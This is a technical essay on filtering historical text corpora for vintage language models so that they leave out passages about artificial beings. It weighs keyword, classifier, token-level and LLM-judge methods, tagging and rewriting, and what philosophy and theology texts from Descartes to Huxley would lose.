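The makers haven't published how much later text got through, but judging whole documents is a plausible weakness. An old book with a short modern introduction still looks old because nearly all of its n-grams are from the right period. Judging whole documents would also miss a digression about an artificial being in a long book on another subject.

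Later text should also be easier to find, because an anachronism filter can look for names and dates that should not appear in the corpus at all. A filter for artificial beings has to deal with words like "machine", "maker" and "servant", which belong in historical text. Other developers of vintage models don't claim to have solved even the anachronism problem. Luo and colleagues, who used fixed rules, acknowledge that completely removing later material from scanned historical text remains difficult. Levine and colleagues are working on more advanced classifiers.

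### Documents, passages or tokens

Removing whole documents is as wasteful for long books with a classifier as with a keyword list. *Deep Ignorance* split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This is reasonable for web pages, which averaged about 1,200 tokens in its main corpus. A book of 100,000 tokens contains 200 passages of 500 tokens. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless passages and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one passage in a harmless book is

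$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

so this rule would delete 87 percent of the harmless books. Real errors would cluster in certain books, which would lower the figure, but probably not enough to make the rule usable. Removing only the flagged passages would cost 1 percent of the text.

A filter can be even more precise and remove individual tokens. Alec Radford, who also worked on talkie, and Neil Rathi tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping knowledge of related biology. In one version, called loss masking, the medical tokens stayed in the model's context, but its predictions of them didn't count toward the training loss. In the other, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens.

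Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering, with less loss of biology ability. The advantage grew with model size. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The document classifier had a higher F-score than the token classifier (0.94 compared with 0.89), but removing a medical document also removes its harmless tokens, even when the document is classified correctly.

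The researchers labelled tokens using features inside a language model that respond to particular subjects. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so the filter could mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then used these labels to train a smaller classifier that read the text in both directions so that it could tell a biological virus from a computer virus.

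Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering out stories about misaligned AI, but they didn't test this. Artificial beings would be harder to filter than medicine because often no single word expresses the idea. In "the machine does not live", every word is harmless by itself. A whole sentence is probably the smallest unit that makes sense to classify, and sentences are also easier to label than tokens. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse.

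The choice between masking and placeholders depends on the purpose of the filter. If the aim is to stop a model from writing as a golem, loss masking might be enough, since the model would not be trained to predict the golem's words. Golems would still appear in the text it processes, though, so a designer who wants to remove the concept would need placeholders. Even placeholders leave traces, since the *Iliad* might still describe someone helping the lame Hephaestus to walk after the golden handmaids are hidden. The models trained on filtered text could also still distinguish medical tokens from others nearly as well as models trained on unfiltered text, perhaps because unfamiliar words are easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

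Even a small increase in label errors, which the researchers introduced at random, also made filtering much less effective. They compensated by lowering the threshold, removing far more text, and training a larger model, which could relearn the harmless material from what remained. This is harder with old books. Luo and colleagues already trained on their 54 billion tokens about two and a half times, so an aggressive filter would leave them repeating an even smaller corpus.

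## What changes when a large language model does the labelling?

A large language model can apply a definition written in plain English, so a designer can start filtering without a word list or thousands of labelled examples. Recent models are reliable on questions of grammar, but less so when the answer depends on irony or metaphor, as it does for many old passages about machines. There is also a new risk that a modern model, trained on a huge amount of writing about AI, may label a passage as being about AI when its writer had no such idea.

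Relabelling means having a large language model judge, tag or rewrite passages according to written instructions. A designer could have the model judge every passage, or have it judge a sample and then train a small classifier on those judgements. The model could also tag target passages instead of deleting them, or rewrite them without the artificial being. All of these methods depend on good instructions.

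### Drafting an instruction

The four criteria turn into questions fairly easily:

> Find each thing in the passage that somebody made, or that the writer calls a machine or automaton. Copy the words that name it, then answer these questions.
>
> 1. Did somebody make it? Answer "no" for people, animals and anything else that was born. A god working as a craftsman counts as a maker.
> 2. Does the writer present it as moving or acting by itself? Answer "yes", "no", "supposed" if the writer only imagines this, or "denied" if the writer rejects it.
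> 3. Does the writer credit it with aims or understanding? Use the same answers.
> 4. Does the writer mean this literally? In a story, answer "yes" if it is true within the story. Count a prediction as literal, but not a supposition.
>
> Base your answers only on the passage, and ignore anything you know about the book.

The model only answers the four questions, and a short program uses the answers to determine whether to remove the passage. The strict rule removes it if all four answers are "yes", and the broad rule removes it if the first is "yes" and the second is "yes" or "supposed". A designer who later switches rules can reuse the answers without paying to run the model again.

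The sentence about iron slaves should get three "yes" answers and a "no" on the fourth question because "slaves" is a figure of speech. Only the broad rule therefore removes it. A large model could probably infer an engine from the iron and coal, whereas the masking method from *Living Machines* would need the word "locomotive".

Huxley's "We are conscious automata" should get a "no" on the first question, because the automata are people. A paragraph that calls a frog only "the automaton" could mislead the model, so supplying the neighbouring paragraphs as context would help.

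Butler's machines should get four "yes" answers. A model is likely to get the fourth question wrong, because it may recognise *Erewhon* as a satire and treat nothing in it as literal. To prevent this, the instruction defines "literally" for stories and tells the model to ignore outside information about the book. A model probably cannot fully follow the second part.

The draft has at least one gap. In the sentence that compares servants to "mere machines", the model could judge the machines, which arguably move by themselves. The designer would have to add that things mentioned only in a comparison don't count. A trial on real text would probably reveal more gaps.

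### Two published prompts

Finance researchers have published filter prompts for a related problem, keeping later knowledge out of post-training examples. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They had gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, mark each example 1 if it contained facts that could become outdated and 0 if it was timeless. They kept 660,421 of 742,055 examples, though separate filters for length and language may have removed some of the rest.

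Most of the prompt covers borderline cases. It includes a rule that naming a real company or product doesn't make a text time-sensitive, followed by ten worked examples. A filter for artificial beings needs a similar distinction, since the word "automaton" alone doesn't mean a passage should be filtered out. The draft instruction above would probably work better with several worked examples.

Kelly and colleagues' prompt also shows how an instruction can miss its purpose. One worked example marks a sentence about React 18, a version of a software library released in 2022, as timeless because the fact won't change. But the training data for a model with a 2013 cutoff shouldn't mention React 18. The prompt has the labelling model judge whether a fact could go out of date, not whether it is too new, so the labelling model could follow the prompt perfectly and still let later knowledge through.

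*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used a more cautious filter. The prompt asked GPT-4.1 whether a conversation contained anything that appeared or became important after 1999, and told it to mark doubtful cases for removal. The model also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and name the suspicious term. The filter kept only conversations that the model passed with a confidence of 10.

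Asking for the suspicious term is a good idea because a program can check that the copied words occur in the passage. This would catch a model reporting a robot that the text doesn't mention. Removing every doubtful case is riskier for old text about machines. The doubtful passages would mostly be ones in which a writer supposes or denies that a made thing can think, so the same arguments would be removed repeatedly.

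### How accurate are the labels?

Large models label the grammar of old texts very well. *Ground Truth Generation for Multilingual Historical NLP using LLMs* (2025) reports that on a checked Chinese sample, they got parts of speech right 98.95 percent of the time and names 94.26 percent of the time. In French, accuracy barely changed across texts from the sixteenth to the twentieth century.

Large language models do worse on rhetoric. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, had GPT-5.5 label 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books for six emotions and for irony, and compared the results with their own labels. Average accuracy on the emotions was 94 percent, but each emotion is absent from most paragraphs, so a labeller that always answered "absent" would also score well. The F-score, which they averaged over presence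 and absence, was 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony, compared with nearly 0.5 for always answering "absent".

Some of the disagreement may be the historians' fault. Johansen and colleagues concede that they can't prove in advance that their labels are better than the model's. They therefore studied two paragraphs closely and concluded that the model had missed the historical context and misjudged the writers' views. Such mistakes would matter when labelling *Erewhon* and Voltaire's conversation about the locomotive.

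Metaphor is similarly hard, even in modern text. In *Metaphor identification using large language models*, Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025) had ten models mark every metaphor in a set of film reviews. The best prompted model, OpenAI's o3, reached a median F-score of 0.73 with instructions alone and 0.76 with worked examples and explanations. With the researchers' full codebook it scored 0.74, so a few good examples may help more than a long rulebook. GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on most of the reviews, reached 0.79. Newer models might do better, but Victorian satire is much harder to read than film reviews.

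*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona, 2025) found that language models' performance on tests of metaphor depended more on features such as shared words and sentence length than on the metaphors themselves. If this holds for labelling, a model could answer "yes" because a passage shares words with the instruction, such as "machine" or "understanding". Poe and Huxley would then be at risk, as they were with the keyword list.

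Human annotators also disagree, so their labels are not a fixed standard. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people judged 30 of the models' answers about history and agreed only moderately. A panel of model judges matched the human majority 86.2 percent of the time. Because the annotators disagreed, no labeller, human or machine, could match all of them, as was also the case with the *Living Machines* sentences.

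### Reading modern AI into old words

Johansen and colleagues warn that large models project modern ideas onto the past because most of their training text is recent. They say instructing a model to adopt a period's viewpoint only partly helps.

The best evidence for this comes from a test of writing rather than labelling. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and had it continue them in the same style. They used another model to estimate when each text was written. The estimates for the real books peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one did not improve the results.

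The experiment suggests that telling a model the date of a text isn't enough to make it set aside the present. It doesn't prove that such a model would misread the books, because recognising a meaning is probably easier than reproducing a style. Many people can understand Homer without being able to write like him.

In a filter for artificial beings, this could cause false alarms. A modern model might label the melancholy Englishman's complaint about drudgery as a prediction of an AI takeover. It could also cause misses, since a model searching for something like a robot may not flag a creature made of flesh. This is a good reason to leave "AI", "robot" and "artificial agent" out of the instruction and refer instead to things that somebody made.

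A modern model has very likely learned from essays that call Talos or the golden handmaids early robots, and may label passages about them by that reputation. It may be more likely to miss an equally clear passage in a forgotten magazine, which has no such reputation. If so, tests on well-known examples would overestimate the filter's recall.

Finance researchers, as He and colleagues describe, mask company names so that a model can't recognise the firm and recall what happened to it. As a similar check, a designer could replace names such as "Frankenstein" and "Talos" with neutral ones and see how many verdicts change. Masking is better as a test than as a permanent step because some names carry information the model needs. Masking "Hephaestus", for example, makes it harder to tell that somebody made the handmaids.

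### Judging every passage

The simplest way to use a large model is to split the corpus into passages of about 500 tokens, send each one to the model with the instruction, and remove the targets. The table shows what this would cost at two illustrative prices, $0.10 and $2 per million input tokens. A designer would need to check current price lists. The draft instruction would add about 250 tokens to each passage.

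| Text | Tokens | At $0.10 | At $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie's corpus, without the instruction | 260 billion | $26,000 | $520,000 |
| Talkie's corpus, with the instruction | 390 billion | $39,000 | $780,000 |
| TypewriterLM's corpus, without the instruction | 54 billion | $5,400 | $108,000 |
| Talkie passages flagged by a classifier, with the instruction | 3.9 billion | $390 | $7,800 |

The last row uses the classifier imagined in the previous section, which flagged about 5.2 million passages.

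Letting the model explain its answers would cost more. If it writes 100 tokens about each passage, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the explanations cost as much as processing the text. That would add $26,000 or $520,000 for talkie's corpus. But many providers charge less for instructions repeated in every request.

A designer who runs an open model on their own hardware can estimate the cost without knowing any prices. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one token takes about six. If the judge has $N_j$ parameters and the new model has $N$, judging the whole corpus once therefore takes this fraction of the training compute:

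$$\frac{2N_j}{6N} = \frac{N_j}{3N}$$

A judge with 4 billion parameters would add about 10 percent to the compute needed to train talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, and a judge as large as talkie would add a third. Processing the instruction with each passage would raise these figures by about half, unless the designer stored and reused that computation. This is far more than the 0.83 percent that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* added, but a team that can train the model could still manage it. People reading one passage a minute would need more than 4,000 working years to label the same text.

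Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. If targets are as rare as the previous section assumed, even a judge that wrongly removed one harmless passage in 1,000 would remove about ten harmless passages for every target. A large model therefore makes more sense as a second stage after a cheaper method, provided the cheaper method misses very few targets.

### Training a small classifier on the verdicts

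The large model can also supply labels for a classifier like the ones in the previous section. EleutherAI's biology filter worked partly this way, with a large model labelling many of the training documents. For old text, the steps might be as follows:

1. Choose about 200,000 passages. A purely random sample would contain only about 20 targets if they make up one passage in 10,000, so the designer should add passages from known works and ones with suggestive words.
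2. Have the large model answer the four questions about each passage. With the instruction included, this would cost about $15 or $300 at the two assumed prices.
3. Have people who know the period check some of the answers, especially the doubtful ones.
4. Train the small classifier on the corrected labels and run it on the whole corpus.

The small classifier isn't necessarily worse than its teacher. On short modern texts, Johansen and colleagues measured 82 percent accuracy for a BERT classifier that other researchers had trained to label emotion, and 59 percent for GPT-5.4. But the classifier did much worse when they had a model rewrite the texts in increasingly old styles. Training on real old text should reduce this problem.

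The main danger is that the classifier will learn the large model's mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but if the large model consistently and wrongly marks passages like Huxley's as targets, the classifier will learn to do the same, and more labels will only reinforce the error.

Johansen and colleagues recommend a correction for systematic errors, which works when the goal is to estimate a total. An expert labels a random sample of $n$ passages out of $N$. Write $f_i$ for the model's verdict on passage $i$ and $y_i$ for the expert's, with 1 for a target and 0 for anything else. The corrected share of targets is

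$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)$$

Suppose the model marks 1 percent of the remaining passages as targets. In a sample of 2,000, it marks 20 and the expert marks 2. The model overcounts by 18 in 2,000, or 0.9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.1 percent. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two passages. The expert could instead read a larger share of the marked passages, as long as the designer knows and accounts for each passage's chance of selection.

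This would give the base rate, which nobody seems to have measured. It wouldn't fix the filter, though, because it corrects the total without showing which passages the model mislabelled.

### Tagging instead of deleting

A designer who doesn't want to lose text can keep the target passages and put a tag in front of each one. During pretraining, the model learns that certain kinds of passage follow the tag. The tag is absent when people use the finished model, so those passages, and perhaps the characters in them, should be less likely to influence its answers.

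False alarms do much less damage here, since the model can still learn from a wrongly tagged sermon. If the designer stores the four answers in a separate file, they can also use a single round of labelling to train one model on tagged text, another with the strict rule and a third with the broad rule.

Tagging doesn't help remove the concept of an artificial agent, and it might even sharpen it. The golden handmaids, Frankenstein's creature and Butler's machines have little in common on the surface, and few Victorian readers would have grouped them together. A tag that appears before all of them, and before little else, would teach the model that they belong together. The tag should at least be a made-up symbol, because a label such as "artificial being" would also give the category a name.

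It is also unclear whether a tag would keep the model from adopting a bad character. Telling the model it is a machine that answers letters could lead it to draw on the tagged passages even without the tag. Any target passages the labeller missed would make this more likely, because such characters would then also appear in untagged text. An experiment could compare tagged, filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus.

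### Rewriting the passage

A large model could also rewrite a passage to remove the artificial being and keep the rest. It would work from the original passage and a list of the words that name the being. A second model would then answer the four questions about the new version, which would replace the original if it passed.

Rewriting works best on passages where deletion would also do little harm. The model could change the professor's remark about iron slaves to "we feed our engines upon coal" with little loss, but deleting that one sentence wouldn't lose much either. After the change, Voltaire's reply that the iron slave needs many other slaves would make no sense, so the model would have to rewrite that too. Removing the artificial being from *Frankenstein* would require a new plot.

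Rewriting is also riskier than deleting. Deletion can leave gaps, but rewriting adds a modern model's prose to the training text. Levine and colleagues ran into this problem with transcription, when modern vision-language models inserted modern facts into old pages they were only supposed to copy. A rewriter has much more freedom than a transcriber, and its mistakes would be hard to find because a fluent sentence is less noticeable than damaged print.

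Some of the errors could reintroduce the concept. In Underwood and colleagues' experiments, up to 20 percent of some models' answers included remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer in 1914 would have made. A model told to remove a thinking machine could similarly write that the machine has no mind of its own, which still raises the idea.

Rewriting could add a lot of new prose. If a designer rewrote every passage flagged by the imagined classifier, a modern model would have written about 1 percent of talkie's corpus. Tice and colleagues' added documents made up roughly the same share of their training text. Those documents probably had more effect than scattered rewrites would, because they all pushed the model in one direction. Even so, the designer would be introducing a modern influence while trying to remove an older one.

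Some evidence favours rewriting. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn 2,048 modern test questions into older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. The older style evidently suited the historical model better. But these were test questions about everyday scenes, where a slight anachronism does less harm than in the training corpus.

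### Can a vocabulary rule help?

Luo and colleagues argue that telling a modern model to imitate historical language isn't enough. Their rule for TypewriterLM's chat training instead limits answers to words from the source passage and a short list of function words. Any numbers must also appear in the source. A program checks each answer and discards it if it breaks the rule, with small allowances for changed word endings, broken hyphens and words that the scanner ran together.

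A designer could apply the same rule to rewritten passages. It would block "robot", "algorithm" and most modern facts, and arguments couldn't change its result, as they can with a model judge. It would also limit rewriting. For example, "we feed our engines upon coal" would pass only if "engines" appeared in the original passage.

However, the rule restricts vocabulary and not meaning. Psalm 115 mocks idols that "have mouths, but they speak not". The sentence "They have mouths, and they speak" uses only the psalm's words and a function word, so it passes, even though it now says that the idols can speak. A stricter rule that let the model only delete words would fail too, because deleting "not" has the same effect. To be safe, the designer would have to let the model remove only whole sentences, so it would no longer be rewriting the text.

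### A vintage model as judge

A vintage model can't read modern AI into old words if its training data contains nothing about modern AI. Levine and colleagues hope to use their vintage models as judges in future chat training, and a designer could try using one to label text for filtering.

Current vintage models are probably too weak to follow the draft instruction. After training, talkie averaged 3.4 out of 5 for following instructions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Fine-tuning for one narrow task might work better. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 1,000 examples to write questions for given answers, and another model accepted 287,860 of the questions it wrote. About 1,000 labelled passages might be enough to teach it to answer the four questions, but people or a modern model would have to label them first.

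A vintage model could also define old words for a stronger judge. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what "coach" meant, it described a vehicle drawn by two horses, but for "gear" it described the parts of a locomotive. A designer could also ask it about "automaton" or "engine". The answers would be rough, because its corpus covers more than two centuries and it tends to give only one sense of a word. A model whose training text ends in 1913 can also misread a text from 1750 by applying Victorian ideas to it.

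Using a vintage judge also seems circular, because to recognise a golem it must have learned from the text that the filter is meant to remove. This is harmless if the judge only answers questions, since the new model never trains on its answers. It becomes a problem if the judge also rewrites passages or writes chat examples, because what it learned about artificial beings could then enter the new model's training text. A model trained on the filtered corpus would avoid this problem, but it would be a poor judge because it would never have learned what to look for.

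## What would theology and philosophy of mind lose?

Philosophy would lose several of its best-known arguments that machines can't think but keep many of the arguments that people are machines, because the broad rule removes imagined machines and keeps claims about people, who were born. Theology would lose fewer passages, though some of them support important arguments about idols, design and free will. The strict rule would do much less damage to both subjects, since philosophers and theologians mostly imagined or denied artificial minds and rarely claimed that one existed.

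### Deleting the machines from Descartes

Part V of Descartes's *A Discourse on Method* is a good place to test a deletion because the passage about machines comes in the middle of a longer argument.

1. Suppose God formed a human body from ordinary matter and gave it no rational soul. It could still do everything that doesn't depend on thought. Its heart would beat because of its structure and heat, just as a clock moves because of its weights and wheels.

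2. Nobody who knows how many movements automata can perform should find this strange. The body is a machine made by God, and a much better one than people can make.

3. Two tests would still expose a machine in human form. It could not hold a conversation, and it would fail at some tasks. Reason is "an universal instrument", but a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each particular action, and no machine could have enough of them for every situation in life.

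4. The same tests separate people from animals. Even the dullest people can express their thoughts, and people born deaf and dumb invent signs. Parrots have the organs for speech but don't understand what they say, so animals have no reason at all.

5. The rational soul cannot come from matter, so God must have created it separately.

6. Such a soul does not depend on the body and need not die with it. Nothing else seems able to destroy it, so we judge that it is immortal.

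The broad rule removes Descartes's automata and his two tests. In the remaining text, he says that we can tell people from animals "by means of these two tests", but the tests are missing. His claim that animals lack reason is still fairly well supported, because he then gives separate evidence about speech.

Without the argument about organs, Descartes's conclusion that the rational soul cannot come from matter loses its premise. His comparison of people with parrots shows at most that existing animals don't reason. Only the argument about organs rules out a better arrangement of matter that does. Descartes says he proved the conclusion in an unpublished treatise, so Part V gives readers little other support for it. His case for immortality is also weaker, because it depends on the soul being independent of the body.

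In Part IV of the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes argues that he can imagine having no body but cannot imagine that he doesn't exist while he is thinking. A model trained on the filtered text could still learn from this that he believed in an immaterial soul, but it would lose the one argument that somebody could check by talking to a machine.

How much a filter would cut from Descartes's *Discourse* depends on the edition. In Project Gutenberg's text, one paragraph of well over a thousand words starts with the difference between blood from veins and blood from arteries, goes on to automata and parrots, and ends with a clock. A filter that removed whole paragraphs would delete all of it. The filter would also have to find several translations. One from 1649, *A Discourse of a Method*, is in a public corpus of old books for training language models.

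### Other arguments that need a machine

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes uses automata to explain politics. He says that life is only a motion of limbs and asks why a watch should not have "an artificial life". He then says that people can also make an artificial man, which is the state. LitCharts' *Leviathan*, a study guide, quotes his comparison of the sovereign to the artificial man's soul, the magistrates to its joints, and reward and punishment to its nerves. The comparison presents the state as something people built, whose parts they can therefore examine and repair.

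According to Bhorat, who has studied Hobbes's use of automata, *Leviathan* mentions them only once. Deleting that opening passage would remove very little text, but it would also remove the explanation of the artificial man, which Hobbes mentions again later when he describes civil laws as its artificial chains.

Hobbes's opening also conflicts with the filter's first criterion, which separates things that somebody made from things that were born. According to an editor's note in a modern version of Hobbes, he begins by rejecting the contrast between art and nature. For him, nature is the art by which God made the world, so people are made things too.

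In *The Monadology* (written in 1714), Leibniz uses a famous thought experiment to argue that perception has no mechanical explanation. He imagines a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk inside, as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

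Philosophers still disagree about how Leibniz's mill argument is supposed to work. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, says this isn't clear. *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* discusses three earlier interpretations and adds a fourth. A model trained without the mill passage could not contribute to this debate or detect that the argument might fail. In the next section of his book, Leibniz calls souls "incorporeal automata", so a filter that removed sections containing the word "automata" would delete that section but keep the mill passage.

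La Mettrie, a French physician writing in 1748, uses automata to argue the opposite. He says Vaucanson needed more skill to build his mechanical flute player than his duck, and would need still more to build a talking man, which nobody should now consider impossible. This directly challenges Descartes's first test. La Mettrie describes the human body as a large watch and calls the soul "but an empty word" for the part of us that thinks. He also suggests that Descartes only pretended to believe in two substances, so that theologians would swallow the poison of his mechanical view of animals.

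Huxley's lecture, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, argues that consciousness has no effect on the body. Besides comparing consciousness to a steam whistle, he compares the body to the works of a clock, the soul to its bell, and consciousness to the sound of the bell.

William James replied to Huxley five years later in *Are We Automata?* (1879). James writes that, on Huxley's theory, feeling is a passenger who may stay on board but not touch the helm. He admits that neither side can prove its case directly, and looks for circumstantial evidence.

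James argues that consciousness evolved slowly and, like an organ, seems to have a use. Simple nervous systems respond reliably, but only to a few things. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres, for example, croaks once for every pinch. A complex brain can respond to slight differences, but it is so unstable that its actions would be close to random without something to guide them. Consciousness could guide them by favoring the responses that serve the animal's interests. He adds that we are most conscious when we hesitate, and that pleasant things are usually good for us, which would be a strange coincidence if feelings had no effects.

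In another argument, James contrasts brains with machines. A damaged machine goes on working blindly in its new way, and a locomotive will run onto an open drawbridge as "cheerfully" as anywhere else. But a damaged brain often recovers its old functions, which James thinks is easier to explain if a mind notices the errors and helps to correct them.

The table shows what the broad rule would do to each text.

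| Text | What the broad rule removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes, 1637 | The automata and the two tests | The comparison of people with animals |
| Hobbes, 1651 | The opening on artificial life | Most of the political theory |
| Leibniz, 1714 | The thinking mill | The claim that only simple substances perceive |
| La Mettrie, 1748 | The talking man | The claim that people are machines |
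| Huxley, 1874 | Bonnet's imagined automaton | The claim that people are conscious automata |
| James, 1879 | The cheerful locomotive | Nearly all of his reply to Huxley |

A model trained on the remaining text would get a distorted account of the debate. The filter would remove the main arguments of Descartes and Leibniz, because they imagine a machine to show what it cannot do. It would keep the claims of La Mettrie and Huxley, who apply the word "machine" to people. Most of James's reply would also survive, but he defends the power of consciousness and doesn't argue that a machine could never have it.

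A keyword list could worsen this loss by removing philosophers' arguments that artificial beings can't think, while keeping stories in which they do, such as those of Homer's handmaids and Frankenstein's creature.

### Idols, clay and clockwork

The Bible's attack on idols depends on made things being unable to act. In Isaiah 44, a man cuts down a tree, burns part of it to roast his meat, carves the rest into a god and asks it to save him. Isaiah's point is that a god that needs a carpenter to make it cannot save him. As with Psalm 115, a filter would have to remove this passage only if its designer wanted to remove the whole concept of an artificial agent. The filtered text would then lack much of the biblical case for worshipping a god that nobody made.

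*Bel and the Dragon*, which the King James Bible of 1611 prints in the Apocrypha, is an early investigation of a supposed automaton. The king of Babylon believes the idol Bel is alive because its food disappears every night. Daniel scatters ashes on the temple floor, and the footprints show that the priests have been using a hidden entrance to come in and eat the food. Poe similarly concluded that a hidden person operated the chess-player. If a filter judged the verses separately, it could remove Daniel's proof and keep the king's claim, or the reverse.

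The golem legends are about the limits of human creation. In the Talmud, the story of Rava's artificial man follows a saying that the righteous could create a world if sin did not hold them back. The man's silence shows how far even a sage falls short of God. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a man could count towards the ten needed for public prayer. He decided against it, partly because the rabbi who met Rava's creature had been willing to return it to dust. Filtering out these texts would remove some of the earliest legal reasoning about whether an artificial person counts as a person.

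The convention about natural kinds keeps Adam in the corpus, although the Talmud uses the word "golem" for his body before it had a soul. But the broad rule removes two biblical passages about clay and its maker, because each supposes a made thing that speaks. Isaiah asks whether such a thing may say of its maker, "He made me not", and Paul uses a similar image to defend God's right to choose whom to save.

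La Mettrie uses the same image against religion. He imagines a watch that denies a "fool of a workman" could have made it, and compares it to people too proud to admit that nature made them. Mary Shelley put Adam's complaint to God, from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, on the title page of *Frankenstein*. A filter that removed her novel because it features an artificial being would also remove a response to Genesis.

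William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) is best known for arguing that someone who finds a watch on a heath will infer that it had a maker, and should infer the same about plants and animals. An obvious objection is that animals reproduce and watches don't. Paley responds by imagining a watch that contains machinery for building another watch, and argues that discovering this would only increase our admiration for the designer. The broad rule could allow the passage about the ordinary watch but not the one about the self-copying watch, so the filtered book would keep the analogy but lose Paley's answer to the objection.

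Arguments about free will also use clockwork, usually as an example of something that lacks freedom. Kant wrote in 1788 that a merely psychological freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, which also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. Huxley said that he would accept being wound up like a clock every day if it made him always do right. *Professor Huxley as a Machine* replies that someone who gives up the freedom to do wrong has no freedom left, because clockwork is meant to remove freedom.

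Huxley defended his view that man is a conscious automaton by arguing that respectable Christians, including Augustine, Calvin and Jonathan Edwards, had held the same view in substance. He also argued that science had raised no new difficulty of principle and had only made an old theological one easier to see. A filter that removed this argument would leave the older books on predestination intact, but a model would be less likely to connect them with the nineteenth-century dispute.

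### People described as tools

Much of the writing about slavery and factories compares people to tools or machines. Neither rule is meant to remove this writing, because the workers it describes were born rather than made, but a classifier trained on the *Living Machines* animacy labels would remove it by mistake.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls a slave a living tool and a tool a lifeless slave. He concludes that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but he admits that the comparison leaves something out when he adds that the master can be friends with him as a man. In the *Politics*, he says that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Removing the self-weaving shuttle would leave his defence of slavery without the one condition under which he says it would be unnecessary.

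Wilson describes how the comparison returned in Victorian Britain, in the language of industrialisation, abolitionism and workers' rights. He also points out that talk of machines can hide who is doing the work, as when writers say the steam engine changed the world.

Andrew Ure's *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), written from the employers' side, describes a factory as a vast automaton whose organs include machines and people. Ure praises the self-acting mule, which workers called the Iron Man, as a creation that would restore order among the workers. Marx quotes Ure in *Capital* (published in English in 1887) and objects that the factory turns the worker into a living part of a lifeless mechanism. Thomas Carlyle had complained in 1829 that people were becoming mechanical in head and heart as well as in hand.

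The broad rule would probably remove Ure's automaton. A filter that also caught the replies would remove much of the language in which critics said that employers treated people as things. The model could still learn how a spinning mule worked and how much cloth a mill produced, but it would learn less about why people objected. The damage would be uneven, like the damage the word list did to C4.

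### What removing a topic costs

In published experiments, such as those by Tice and colleagues, removing a small topic from the training data hardly affects a model's general ability. But tests of general ability would probably not detect the losses described above.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which five depend on arguments about machine minds. A model that used to answer all five correctly and now gets them all wrong loses half a percentage point. If its score is near 50 percent, the standard error is

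$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points, so the loss would disappear in the noise.

A better design measures the neighbouring subject separately. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* did this when it removed medicine and measured what happened to biology. For a model trained on historical text, the subjects to retain and measure would be philosophy of mind and theology. Nobody seems to have run that experiment.

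*DETER* (2026) gives some idea of how permanent the effects of filtering might be. Its experiments used medical text and models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical research, roughly the length of *Frankenstein*, the largest filtered model matched the loss (the average prediction penalty) of a model trained without any filter. *DETER* also tested suppression, which trains a model against the unwanted text. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, but suppression is another possible source of collateral damage, and the paper leaves the size of that damage as an open question.

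The researchers warn that these results may not carry over to other subjects or larger models. EleutherAI's filtered models resisted relearning for much longer, though on different material. If philosophy takes as little training to relearn as medicine did in these small models, a historian could restore Descartes and Leibniz by training a copy of a finished model on the deleted passages. The designer should therefore keep those passages in a separate file. Such easy relearning would also be a problem for the filter, because a modest amount of missed text might teach the model much of what the designer had removed.

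### Exempting the philosophers

The simplest way to protect these arguments is to exempt whole subjects. Library catalogues sort books by subject, so a designer could filter everything except philosophy and religion. This would save the *Discourse*, *Leviathan* and most of the theology with almost no extra work.

The exemption would not protect the debate in magazines and newspapers. In November 1874, The Spectator quoted Huxley's sentence about conscious automata in full, along with his steam whistle comparison, and objected to both. Because a catalogue would file the magazine as a periodical, the exemption would protect Huxley's collected essays but not his critics' articles.

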